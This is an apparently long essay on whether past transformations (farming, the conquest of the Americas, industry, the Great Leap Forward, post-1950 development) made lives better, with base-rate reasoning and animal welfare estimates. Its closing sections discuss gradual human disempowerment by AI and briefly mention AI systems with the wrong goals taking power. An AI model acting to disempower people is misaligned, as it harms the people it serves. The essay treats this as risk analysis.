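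*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, compares the question to the writer G. K. Chesterton's rule that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should leave it alone until he has found out what it was for. The same three answers can apply to social reforms. A hot country where shops close every afternoon might not need the rule once it has air conditioning. A law that let fathers choose their daughters' husbands may have lasted because it served fathers. No medieval government could have kept a national register of land that anyone could search in seconds.

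But the question has less force for societies than for bodies. Natural selection has tested kidneys over hundreds of millions of years, while many laws are at most a few decades old. When an old custom survives in many separate societies, that is some evidence that it does something useful, but a tax rule from 1970 may have survived only through neglect.

### Values that are hard to test

Hanson thinks the process that once produced useful customs has broken down. One farmer can try a new plough while the neighbours keep the old one, and everyone can compare the harvests. Norms about marriage, religion or how many children to have are much harder for one family to vary, because neighbours punish those who break them. Hanson writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that such values get a real test only when the whole community that shares them grows or dies out. He calls it "cultural drift" when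 shared norms and values change and selection doesn't correct the change.

In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains why he thinks drift has become much worse. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures. Their surroundings changed slowly, and war, famine and disease soon removed the cultures whose customs worked badly. Since then, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and the world's elites have come to share much the same outlook. Cultures now rarely die, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years and people admire activists for changing norms. As a result, there is less variety and weaker selection, while customs and conditions both change faster. Hanson's main evidence of harm is falling birth rates, and he suspects that rising mental illness and excessive regulation are further examples.

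Some of this drift might be predictable. Hanson thinks farming cultures pushed people towards hard work, self-control and large families, and that rich societies are now moving back towards the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy. *Abstraction Worsens Drift* adds that modern people increasingly inherit broad ideals instead of specific rules. Ideals go out of date more slowly, but they are harder to copy accurately because each person has to guess them from what others do.

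If nothing interrupts these trends, Hanson expects population to fall, innovation to stall and small religious groups with many children to take over. The Amish number about 400,000 and have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate they would pass 8 billion in a little under 300 years. This would take 14 doublings in a row, with very few people leaving or changing their ways. That seems a lot to assume, since Hanson's own theory is that cultures drift once they become large, rich and safe.

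One objection is that adaptive does not mean good. Hanson calls a custom adaptive if the group that follows it survives and spreads. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replaced today's liberal cultures, selection would be working as it should. Hanson replied that people would lose things they value about their culture, and that the fall of a global culture would cause widespread damage. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that drift is bad from the standpoint of people who like their present culture, not in itself.

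A commenter on Overcoming Bias suspected that selection tends to make people behave worse. If so, drifting away from what selection produced could be good. Peasant cultures that survived frequent wars, for example, presumably had customs that helped win them. Another commenter asked whether people would be better off today if culture had stopped changing in 1500. Most people would say no, although many of the changes since then would have horrified people in 1500.

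The values that matter most may hardly drift at all. Commenters on Overcoming Bias distinguished ultimate values, such as avoiding pain and hunger, from the norms that help people achieve them. Ultimate values are largely innate, and if a useful norm disappears, people can work it out again from what they want. This argument is persuasive for a norm whose purpose is easy to see, such as driving on one side of the road. It's less persuasive for adding ash to maize, because the cooks didn't know what the ash was for. Knowing the purpose isn't always enough either, since the Polar Inuit knew what kayaks were for but still couldn't recreate them.

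Another commenter argued that people choose between ideas by checking whether they fit together, so bad values can lose support without any culture dying out. Hanson answered that coherence is of limited use for choosing between values. He also conceded that selection has been good enough for technology's local and short-term effects, but not for its global and long-term ones, which he thinks have so far been small enough to neglect. This makes the distinction between well-tested tools and untested values less sharp.

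The prediction that innovation will collapse is probably the weakest part of the argument. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* is otherwise sympathetic, but it notes that the economist whose model Hanson relies on says the model's results are not a forecast. It also quotes Boyd and Richerson, who expect universities and other specialised institutions to keep innovation going with fewer people. Hanson has become a bit more optimistic in case broadly human-level AI arrives before the decline.

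We still have good reason to worry about shared values that change everywhere at once, because nobody could then compare the results with anything. But this concern isn't good evidence that modern values have become worse. Birth rates have fallen, but we can't tell from that whether new norms about, say, punishing children or caring for the old have made lives better.

### What adaptation needs

People need variety to find out what works. The Polar Inuit recovered because another group still made kayaks, and people can improve a website by running two designs side by side. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, link differences in diversity among prehistoric populations to later differences in how well societies could adapt, though we can learn little from this about how much diversity a modern country needs.

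Variety is of little use unless people get feedback, meaning that they can see the harm and connect it with its cause. They can taste the bitterness of manioc immediately, but they get almost no feedback about the last traces of cyanide. The information also has to reach somebody with the power to act. Konzo mostly affects poor families in remote parts of Africa, which Nzwalo and Cliff think helps explain why it got so little attention.

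Adaptation also takes time, and the time available depends on how soon the next change comes. *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering* compares this to driving, where the road must not turn faster than the driver can see the bends and steer. A website's owners can correct a mistake in weeks, but children who learn a harmful norm from their parents may pass it on before anyone notices a problem. A transformation driven by AI might leave much less time to adapt than earlier ones did.

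Finally, the errors have to be survivable. Franklin's men did not survive their mistakes, so only other people could learn from them. If a mistake affects everyone, there may be no one left to learn from it.

A country meets all these conditions if it lets ten towns try a new way of paying for elder care. The towns can differ, families will complain if the care is bad, and the other towns can wait for the results or help if a scheme runs out of money. A worldwide switch to a single high-yielding crop would meet only the feedback condition. If a new disease attacked the crop, everyone would soon know, but farmers would have no other seed to plant, the next harvest would be months away, and no region would have food to spare.

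## What past transformations did to people's and animals' lives

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in past cases of the same kind. To find one for transformative change, a forecaster has to examine how each of the few changes that were large enough affected the people who lived through it, later generations and animals.

For most of history nobody recorded how people felt about their lives, so the evidence comes from bones, parish registers and army records. Height is the measure that goes back furthest. Children who are often hungry or ill grow less, so a fall in a population's average height suggests that childhood became harder.

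### Farming

People in the Middle East began farming about 12,000 years ago, and people in several other regions later started independently. In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos collected studies of skeletons from nineteen regions. Most of the contributors found more signs of infection, anaemia and interrupted growth in farmers than in earlier foragers. The book concluded that farming had made life worse and probably shorter, and this became the standard view.

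Skeletons can be misleading, though. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that disease takes time to mark a bone. A child who dies quickly of an infection leaves a clean skeleton, while one who recovers may leave a scarred one, so more scars could mean that more children were surviving. The average age at death in a cemetery is also a poor guide to how long people lived. Farming populations were growing, and a growing population has more children, and so more child deaths, even if each child's chances of survival are unchanged.

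Comparing heights raises a different problem, because Europe's first farmers were mostly descended from migrants and may have been shorter for genetic reasons. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared height estimated from bones with height predicted from DNA for 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers before them. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. With a further correction for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, which would appear by chance about 12% of the time. Marciniak and colleagues report that earlier studies of bones alone found gaps of around 10 cm in parts of Europe and the eastern Mediterranean, so the harm to children's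 growth was probably real but smaller than those studies suggested.

By the Iron Age, several thousand years after farming arrived, people had regained about 3.3 cm of the 3.8 cm of height they had lost. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe, describes a gradual recovery lasting 6,000 years.

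Farming may not have caused all of the decline. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, measured 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that in some regions people had been getting smaller long before they farmed. In the Levant, men's heights fell between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago and then held steady. In China, body size was fairly stable. In central and northern Europe, people grew taller after farming arrived, perhaps because they had begun to drink milk and evolved the ability to digest it as adults. But *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling heights in 14 separate analyses from several continents. Farming probably harmed health in many places, but less uniformly than the 1984 book suggested.

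Some of the harm from farming seems to have come very late. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched the remains of 1,313 people for the DNA of microbes. Diseases that people catch from animals first appear about 6,500 years ago and peak about 5,000 years ago, thousands of years after the first farms. The method is likely to miss some infections, including tuberculosis, so the true start may be earlier. Even so, an observer judging farming after its first three or four centuries could easily have missed one of the largest harms of keeping livestock.

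Human populations adapted to the new diseases through natural selection. Maravall-López, Truong and colleagues (2026) trace this adaptation over the last 10,000 years in Europe and western Asia in *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system*. But it did not help the people who died because they had less resistance to the diseases.

Farming could spread even if it made people smaller and sicker, because farmers had more children. In the central Mediterranean, people were shortest about 6,500 years ago, while their numbers were growing, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*. Pregnancies and fighting infection may have used energy that would otherwise have gone into growth. World population rose from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 10 million in 7,000 BCE. Someone who holds the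 total view could therefore call farming an improvement even if the average life got worse, as long as the extra lives were worth living.

Farming also made societies more hierarchical. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky guesses that between half and all foragers had lived in mobile bands with little formal hierarchy, whereas nearly all early farming states had rulers and slaves. He thinks the rate of violent death roughly doubled when people settled down, and he could find no clear early benefit for the average person. Infant and child deaths, for example, seem to have been about as common before farming as after it. His estimate of how much worse life became depends heavily on how foragers lived. Pinker and others think many had settled in rich river valleys, where some later foragers also kept slaves. If so, the shift to farming did less harm.

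### Ten thousand years without a clear trend

In *Has Life Gotten Better?* (2021), Karnofsky tried to chart the average quality of human life since our species began. He concludes that life probably got worse with farming, that nobody knows what happened over most of the next ten thousand years, and that life improved rapidly after the Industrial Revolution and is now better than ever. *Three wild speculations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly estimates that wellbeing rose sharply after industrialization. Its estimates for earlier periods go up and down, but by so little compared with the later rise that they look flat on the same chart.

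There is very little evidence about people's lives before industrialization. Karnofsky checked the 73 charts that Pinker uses in *Enlightenment Now* to show that the world has improved. Only six begin before 1700, and only one before 1300. When he listed sixteen aspects of life, such as hunger, freedom, friendship and mental health, he marked eight of them "Unknown" for the whole period from the start of farming to 1800. His own chart is based mostly on income. He gave foragers a bonus for their freer way of life, equivalent to quadrupling the income of three-quarters of them, and calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. Without the bonus, the chart's dip after the start of farming would largely disappear.

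Estimates from skeletons put prehistoric life expectancy at around 20 years, compared with about 35 among recent foragers and in eighteenth-century Sweden. He doubts the low figure, but says that if it is right, health may have been improving slowly all along, which would change his mind. Better evidence that foragers were happy could instead persuade him that technology has done more harm than good.

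England has one of the longest records of height, and it shows that average height rose and fell. Galofré-Vilà, Hinde and Guntupalli, in *Heights across the last 2000 years in England*, estimated the heights of 921 men from their thigh bones. The average was 168–169 cm under the Romans, 173 cm in the twelfth century, and under 168 cm for the skeletons from the Black Death of 1348–49. From about 1400 until after 1600 the average was back at 172–173 cm, although few skeletons survive from those centuries. By the early nineteenth century Englishmen were about as tall as they had been in Roman times.

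Averages like these can also hide the people who died. The Black Death killed close to half the population, and the survivors had more land each and grew more food per person. Anyone who looked only at the survivors could mistake one of the worst disasters in English history for an improvement. Height can also mislead, by making the past look better than it was. Men born between 1400 and 1700 were about as tall as men in the twentieth century, but life expectancy was below 40 for most of that period.

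### The conquest of the Americas

The arrival of Europeans in the Americas was probably the worst transformation on record for the people already living there. In *Earth System Impacts of the European Arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (2019), Alexander Koch and colleagues combined 119 regional estimates and put the Indigenous population in 1492 at about 60 million, with half of the plausible values between 45 and 78 million. They estimate that this population had fallen by about 90% by 1600, a loss of around 55 million people, or roughly a tenth of everyone in the world.

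The population of the Americas before European contact is very uncertain. In 1939 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber put it at only 8.4 million, while in 1966 Henry Dobyns suggested 90 million or more. Despite this tenfold disagreement, scholars agree that the population fell by more than half over the next century or so, because people died and fewer children were born.

Smallpox, measles and other new diseases caused most of the deaths, and war, forced labour and hunger made them deadlier. The Polar Inuit recovered from their epidemic because healthy neighbours brought them the skills they had lost. In much of the Americas the neighbours were ill too, and the newcomers who might have helped were taking the land. The Native population of the United States didn't reach its lowest point, about a quarter of a million, until around 1900.

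The conquest also harmed Africans. Slave traders put about 12.5 million of them on ships across the Atlantic, and nearly 2 million died on the way.

Other people gained a great deal, because potatoes and maize from the Americas fed growing populations elsewhere. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian estimated in 2011 that the potato alone accounts for about a quarter of population growth in Europe, Asia and Africa between 1700 and 1900. A historian in Ireland or northern China could describe the exchange of crops as a blessing, even in a century that a historian in Mexico could describe as catastrophic.

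### Industry

Britain industrialised first, from about 1760, and economic historians have long argued about whether its workers gained. In Charles Feinstein's wage series, as summarised by Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, the average working-class family's living standards rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. That is at most about 0.2% a year, too slow for most people to notice within a lifetime.

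Heights in Britain seem to have fallen while wages were rising slowly. Cinnirella's *Optimists or pessimists?* (2008) found that nutrition, as measured by height, got substantially worse between 1740 and 1865, with a partial recovery only for people born between 1805 and 1814. He suggests that the enclosure of common land and the decline of work done at home may partly explain this. The United States had a similar puzzle. If the fall was real, modernisation made the average person worse off, at least in the short run, according to the World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (2015).

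The measured decline in heights may not have been entirely real. A column republished by KRTK KTI, a Hungarian economics institute, attributes much of it to the sources, because many of the heights come from volunteer soldiers. When civilian jobs improve, healthy and well-fed men have less reason to join the army, so the average recruit can get shorter even if the population doesn't. This is a serious objection to any series that relies on volunteers, but it isn't evidence that heights rose.

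Mortality is a third kind of evidence. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in Britain's largest towns fell sharply, to 29–30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, notes that their figures for the 1830s come from Glasgow alone and those for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. She agrees that deaths among young children rose between about 1830 and 1870, but they also rose in the countryside, and the timing fits a more dangerous strain of scarlet fever better than it fits factories. In a 2021 reply, *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, Davenport maintained that there is no robust evidence of a major fall in urban life expectancy.

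Eighteenth-century cities were even deadlier. In London, life expectancy was perhaps 18–22 years in the early and middle decades of the century, and roughly a third of babies died before their first birthday. Davenport shows that life expectancy in England as a whole rose between about 1760 and 1820, while large numbers of people were moving to towns, then hardly changed until the 1870s. One important reason for the early rise was that inoculation, and later vaccination, brought smallpox under control.

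The first three generations of industrial workers probably gained very little, and some lost, but the evidence doesn't support a general collapse. The large gains came later, and a weaver born in 1790, whose trade the power loom destroyed, saw almost none of them. Life expectancy in England and Wales was about 40 in the middle of the nineteenth century and is about 81 today. British towns became as healthy as the countryside in the 1930s, and then healthier.

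British statistics leave out the worst-off people in the industrial economy, the enslaved people who grew cotton in the American South. By the 1850s Lancashire's mills got most of their cotton from there. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860, largely because cotton had become so profitable. Counting them makes the first century of industry look much worse than British wages and heights suggest.

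### The Great Leap Forward

The changes described so far were mostly unplanned. China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was a deliberate attempt to remake a whole society. Its leaders wanted to compress industrialisation into a few years. It was a smaller change than the adoption of farming or industry, but it altered how more than 500 million rural people worked, ate and lived.

The government moved farmers into large communes, replaced family kitchens with canteens and sent millions of people to make steel in small furnaces. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests. The state then took its share of grain based on the harvest it expected, which left many villages with too little to eat.

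*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, 2015) cites estimates of between 16.5 and 45 million deaths. A middle figure of 30 million would be nearly one in twenty people in China. The paper found that the countryside as a whole still had enough food to prevent a severe famine. Death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, because the state took a larger share from productive regions and couldn't adjust when harvests fell short.

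A government that heard about the hunger early could have left more grain in the villages. But when the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and officials learned to keep quiet. China's leaders had abandoned most of the programme by 1962. The famine did survivors lasting harm. Yuyu Chen and Li-An Zhou estimated in 2007 that people born in 1959 would have grown about 3 cm taller without it, a loss close to the one that Marciniak and colleagues found in Europe's first farmers.

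Chinese life expectancy is now about 78, up from about 44 in 1950. The rise owes much to basic health care, schooling and the market reforms that began in 1978, and nothing to the Great Leap Forward. This one disaster also shouldn't be treated as typical of planned change. Japan's government rebuilt the country's schools, army, tax system and industry after 1868 without a comparable disaster for its people, though its new army later devastated much of Asia.

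### Since 1950

The period since 1950 is the best evidence for optimism, because most people alive when it began lived to see the gains. The share of the world's children who died before the age of five fell from more than a fifth in 1950 to 3.7% in 2023, according to the United Nations. Global life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to 73.3 in 2024. It fell by more than a year and a half during the COVID-19 pandemic but soon recovered.

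About 2.3 billion people, more than two in five, lived in extreme poverty in 1990 by the World Bank's current standard of $3 a day. By 2025 the number had fallen to a little over 800 million, about one in ten. Figures for earlier periods are rougher, but the economic historian Michail Moatsos estimates that three-quarters of the world's people couldn't afford basic food, heating and shelter in 1820.

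Some of the causes are unusually clear. Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that vaccination had prevented 154 million deaths in fifty years and accounted for 40% of the fall in infant deaths. A vaccine protects the child who receives it, so nobody had to wait several generations for the benefit. A factory or a new system of government, by contrast, changes who has power over whom, and the people with the least power may lose before anyone compensates them.

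Life expectancy also fell in some places. AIDS cut it by more than ten years in several southern African countries before treatment reversed the fall. In Russia, men's life expectancy dropped by about six years between 1990 and 1994, as the Soviet economy broke up. Trends in violence are harder to judge than trends in health. Karnofsky accepts that everyday killing has become rarer over several centuries, but he can't find a robust decline once he includes wars and mass atrocities.

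### Counting the animals

These figures cover only people. In a companion essay on the industrial era, Karnofsky concludes that life has got better "for humans (not for animals)". He leaves animals out of his main charts because including them makes the overall picture too hard to judge.

In 1961 the world's farmers slaughtered about 8 billion land animals for meat. They now slaughter more than 80 billion a year, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. About nine in ten are chickens. A typical meat chicken lives for about six weeks in a crowded shed and grows so fast that it may struggle to support its own weight. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that about three-quarters of farmed land animals live in factory farms.

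Farmed fish are even more numerous. Governments record them by weight, so Alison Mood and colleagues estimated their number by dividing the tonnage of each species by the typical weight of one fish. In *Estimating Global Numbers of Farmed Fishes Killed for Food Annually from 1990 to 2019* (2023), they put the 2019 total at about 124 billion, with a range of 78 to 171 billion, which was nine times the 1990 total. Most of these fish had no legal protection for their welfare. Fishing boats catch another one to two trillion wild fish a year, though these live freely until they are caught.

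Whether this reverses the verdict depends on how bad these lives are and how much they count. Suppose each of today's 8 billion people is 5 points better off, on some scale of wellbeing, than people were before industry. About 24 billion of the more than 30 billion farmed land animals alive at any moment are in factory farms. Suppose each factory-farmed animal is 5 points below the level at which a life is neither good nor bad, and a point of animal wellbeing counts w times as much as a point of human wellbeing. The human gain is 8 × 5 = 40 billion points, and the animal loss is 24 × 5 × w = 120w billion. The loss is larger than the gain if w is more than one-third.

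Many people would give a chicken much less weight than that. But if 100 billion farmed fish are also alive, and their lives are equally bad, the loss becomes 124 × 5 × w = 620w billion points, and a w of only about 6.5% is enough to cancel the whole improvement since industrialization.

All the inputs except the numbers of people and animals are guesses. Scientists know much less about what fish feel than about what chickens feel. If some farmed animals have lives worth living, as cattle on good pasture may, then breeding more of them could be a gain. Someone who values extra human lives would also count the billions of people who exist only because of industry, so animals would need more weight for the total to be negative. Even so, the calculation shows that a person can accept every favorable statistic about human progress and still reasonably think the world has got worse.

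The overall effect on wild animals is also uncertain. People have hunted wild mammals and taken over their habitats, which is partly why livestock now weigh more than ten times as much as all wild mammals together. Whether having fewer wild animals is a loss depends on whether their lives contain more good than bad. Many of those lives end in hunger or disease soon after birth, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the balance.

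### The record by time and by standpoint

The table gives what followed each change, which isn't always what the change caused.

| Change | Measure | First generations | Later | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, from about 12,000 years ago | Height | About 3–4 cm shorter than expected in Europe; little change in some other regions | Mostly recovered after several thousand years | Slaves and subjects of early states |
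| Conquest of the Americas, from 1492 | Population | Fell by about 90% in a century | Slow, partial recovery; new crops fed other continents | Native Americans, enslaved Africans |
| Industry in Britain, from about 1760 | Wages, height, life expectancy | Wages up by less than 15% in 70 years; heights probably down; life expectancy up, then flat | Life expectancy doubled | Displaced craftsmen, enslaved cotton workers |
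| Great Leap Forward, 1958–62 | Deaths | 16.5–45 million died | Growth after leaders dropped the policy | Chinese villagers |
| World development since 1950 | Child deaths, life expectancy, poverty | Deaths before age five fell from over 20% to 3.7% | Too early to say | Farmed chickens and fish |

Of the five transformations, only the period since 1950 was clearly good for people in its first fifty years or so. A generous reading of British wages and life expectancy would add industrialization. After two hundred years, industrialization had clearly succeeded, but early farmers were probably no better off than foragers, and the Native population of the Americas was still far below its old level. The other two changes are too recent to judge over two hundred years, so one in three was clearly good over that period.

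All five transformations look good when judged by how people live today, since the average person in each of the places affected is healthier and richer than the average person there before the change. But this counts one success, the improvements of the last two centuries, five times. Those improvements reached the descendants of farmers, conquered peoples and famine survivors alike, and without them the potato would be the only benefit left to cite in favour of the conquest.

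Counting farmed animals makes little difference, on present evidence, to how we judge the first centuries of most of these changes, but it makes a large difference to how we judge their results today. If factory-farmed lives are bad and count for enough, the number of good outcomes today falls from five out of five to none, again because one recent development, factory farming, affects every row of the table. The period since 1950 then goes from the clearest success in the table to a possible failure.

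## Whether the historical record applies to a radically different society

The optimistic argument assumes that whatever made past changes turn out well will also affect the next one. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in a discussion transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards that stayed flat for most of human history and then rose sharply. He credits the rise to people who had "just done things that are good, without visualizing where they're going". He thought that philanthropists should look into the largest risks but also keep doing ordinary good things, because those had the better track record.

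Yudkowsky distinguished a future of business as usual from one in which something weird happened, such as the development of AI that could improve itself. He expected both the best and the worst outcomes to come from the second. New products usually start expensive and spread as they get cheaper, so people have time to see them coming. He didn't expect self-improving AI or an engineered disease to arrive so gradually.

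Karnofsky didn't expect a smooth curve either. He drew a staircase and guessed that one step would be AI as capable as people. Both men also doubted Hanson's attempt to predict the next jump in economic growth from earlier ones, since it relied on only three to five data points. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser accepted that "normal good stuff" had a good record, but worried that faster growth would now speed up research on making AI powerful more than research on making it safe. They were much less sure of this than of their other views about AI.

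Karnofsky later moved some way towards them. He had been pessimistic about any project that people couldn't test and adjust along the way. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he became more hopeful after studying the history of philanthropy and finding many people who had achieved a lot through foresight. He thought there were enough of them to matter even after allowing for survivorship bias, the tendency to remember successes and forget failures. In the same year, he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he was making AI risk a major priority for his organisation.

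In 2021 he compared the world to a ship in Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, where rowing means speeding up science and growth, and steering means preparing for particular future events. He thought the best argument for rowing was "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well." He expected rowing to keep helping for at least a few decades, but he was wary of a dramatic acceleration. He now favoured steering, although he knew of hardly anyone who had successfully anticipated and influenced a development more than 10 or 20 years away. He favoured it mainly because he thought the most important coming events, such as advanced AI, were easier to foresee than those of the past. He had therefore come to doubt that growth would keep being as beneficial, or long-range planning as unsuccessful, as the historical record suggested.

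### How little a few cases prove

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a short record. If something has succeeded k times in n tries, its estimated chance of succeeding next time is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule assumes that every try has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first try all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A given p would produce k successes and n − k failures with a probability proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so each value of p gets that much weight. The estimate is the weighted average of p, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

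chance = ∫ pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp ÷ ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The answer for transformative change depends heavily on what people count.

| Way of counting | Good cases | Chance that the next is good |
|---|---|---|
| Five transformations, judged after about fifty years | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| Farming a failure, industry a success | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Farming and industry both successes, judged by life today | 2 of 2 | 75% |
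| Every decade since about 1820 | 20 of 20 | 95% |

Four people could agree about everything that happened and still choose different rows. The last row has the most cases, but its 95% is less reliable than it looks because the twenty decades weren't separate tests. The same industrial growth improved lives in all of them, so they are closer to one success in one try, which gives 67%. They also all belong to the same transformation, while the forecast is about a new one.

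Even the 75% estimate is uncertain. After two successes in two tries, there is still a one in eight chance that p is below 0.5. After one success in two tries, there is about a 10% chance that p is below 0.2 and the same chance that it is above 0.8.

The estimate also depends heavily on Laplace's starting assumption, which treats people as if they had already seen one success and one failure. Suppose a pessimist instead starts as if there had been one success and nine failures, and an optimist as if there had been nine successes and one failure. Their initial estimates of success are 10% and 90%. After seeing one good transition and one bad one, they move only to 17% and 83%. Ben Garfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that when risks are hard to analyse, evidence and arguments can move people only so far, so their estimates depend mostly on where they started. He suspects that some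 people who worry about AI start with a risk estimate near 50%, while he and others start low and expect to be given arguments for going higher.

Choosing which past cases to count is known as the reference class problem. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* asks whether advanced AI belongs with technological revolutions or with the arrival of a new and smarter species. Technological revolutions have mostly left later people better off, but when humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. The essay concedes that the cases are so few and so different that a forecaster's view of what is changing could easily outweigh any base rate.

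The essay's own method illustrates the difficulty. Its author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of the people it first affected. ChatGPT supplied five such cases. The author admits that the question was leading, and a commenter replied that electricity and telephones had helped most people as soon as they were connected. The essay also makes an exception for vaccines and sanitation, which were good from the start. Someone who classed AI with vaccines would therefore get a much more favorable base rate than someone who classed it with farming.

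### What produced the gains

A forecaster who can't settle on a reference class can still ask what caused the past gains and whether the same cause will operate next time. In Karnofsky's comparison, rowing may have helped only because the ship happened to point towards warmer waters. If so, rowing will stop helping once the ship passes through them.

Some causes of past improvement should carry over well. A vaccine protects people by training their immune systems, whether a person or a machine designed it. Other causes are less certain to last. Wages rose in industrial countries because machines made workers more productive and employers competed to hire them. If machines could do the whole job, employers would have no reason to compete for workers. Voting rights spread partly because governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions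 had served in the First World War.

Often nobody knows what caused a good historical record. In 2014 Karnofsky thought modern growth might depend on some ingredient that people didn't understand and could lose. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, had told him a few months earlier, in the *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, that very little was known about the long-run effects of economic development and faster technological progress. If people don't know the cause, they can't check whether it is still there, so a good record is much weaker evidence about a society that works differently.

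### If the economy stops needing people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed human work and cooperation. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence could weaken, even without a sudden jump in what AI can do or an AI that is trying to take over.

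In the economy, the process could start when AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs. A firm that kept its human staff would lose business to rivals that didn't. As wages fell, ordinary people would have less to spend, so firms would produce less for them and more for whoever still had money. Governments would get their revenue from AI companies instead of workers. They could also use AI in place of officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse an order, so they would face less risk in ignoring citizens.

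Culture would lose a safeguard too. In the past, a group whose customs left its members unable to work would soon have lost out to other groups. If machines did the work, such customs could spread without making the group poorer. Changes in one area would also make changes in the others easier. For instance, AI companies could use their profits to lobby for weaker rules, and AI-written media could persuade people to accept them.

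Countries that live on oil money provide a partial test. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by taxes on AI to one funded by oil, which has less reason to look after its people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse". But *Token Taxes* overstates the evidence when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose citizens get free schooling and health care, although they have little say in how they are governed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one despite its large oil income. Oil states are therefore better evidence that people could lose political influence than that they would become poor.

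Being needed has also never been enough to protect people. Cotton planters in the American South needed enslaved workers, and China's leaders needed the grain grown by the farmers who starved. People did better when they could also refuse to work, move away or vote. Employers no longer need pensioners, by contrast, but governments spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. So if elections still influenced governments, people could lose their economic value without losing everything else.

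*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed criticism. It accepts that people might stop earning wages, but argues that some of them would still own the machines. If AI systems can't own anything, all the income goes to human owners, and if they can, governments could tax them at more than 50%. People with money would also still decide which films and ideas succeeded. A few dozen people lead the most important governments and AI companies. If their AI systems were honest, these leaders would hear that they were about to lose control and could cooperate to prevent it. The essay concludes that power would probably end up with a small elite unless the AI systems had the wrong goals. Its guess is that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

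This is a convincing reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it gives little reassurance to anyone outside the elite. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorest half of the world's adults receive about 8% of all income and own about 2% of all wealth. Suppose the world's income rises from 100 to 1,000, all income then comes from wealth, and everyone's share of wealth stays the same. The poorest half would then receive 20 instead of 8. They would be much richer on average, but their share of income would have fallen from 8% to 2%, and those who owned nothing would depend entirely on charity or the state. This future might count as an improvement on the present, but it could still be a disaster compared with the best feasible future if the owners used their power badly.

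The same essay argues that people could deal with a gradual problem as it appeared, probably with help from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, likewise complains that stories of gradual decline leave out conflict and resistance, so they include the feedback that makes matters worse but not the feedback that would slow the decline. People also respond to what they expect. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their savings, and fear of AI could similarly cause strikes, bans or upheaval before the technology had replaced many people.

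Jedlička is right that a society wouldn't simply watch this happen. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so workers would have the most power to resist early on, when the danger was still easy to doubt. For a similar reason, *Token Taxes* recommends passing a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to care about the people the tax is meant to help.

### Whether people ever controlled the future

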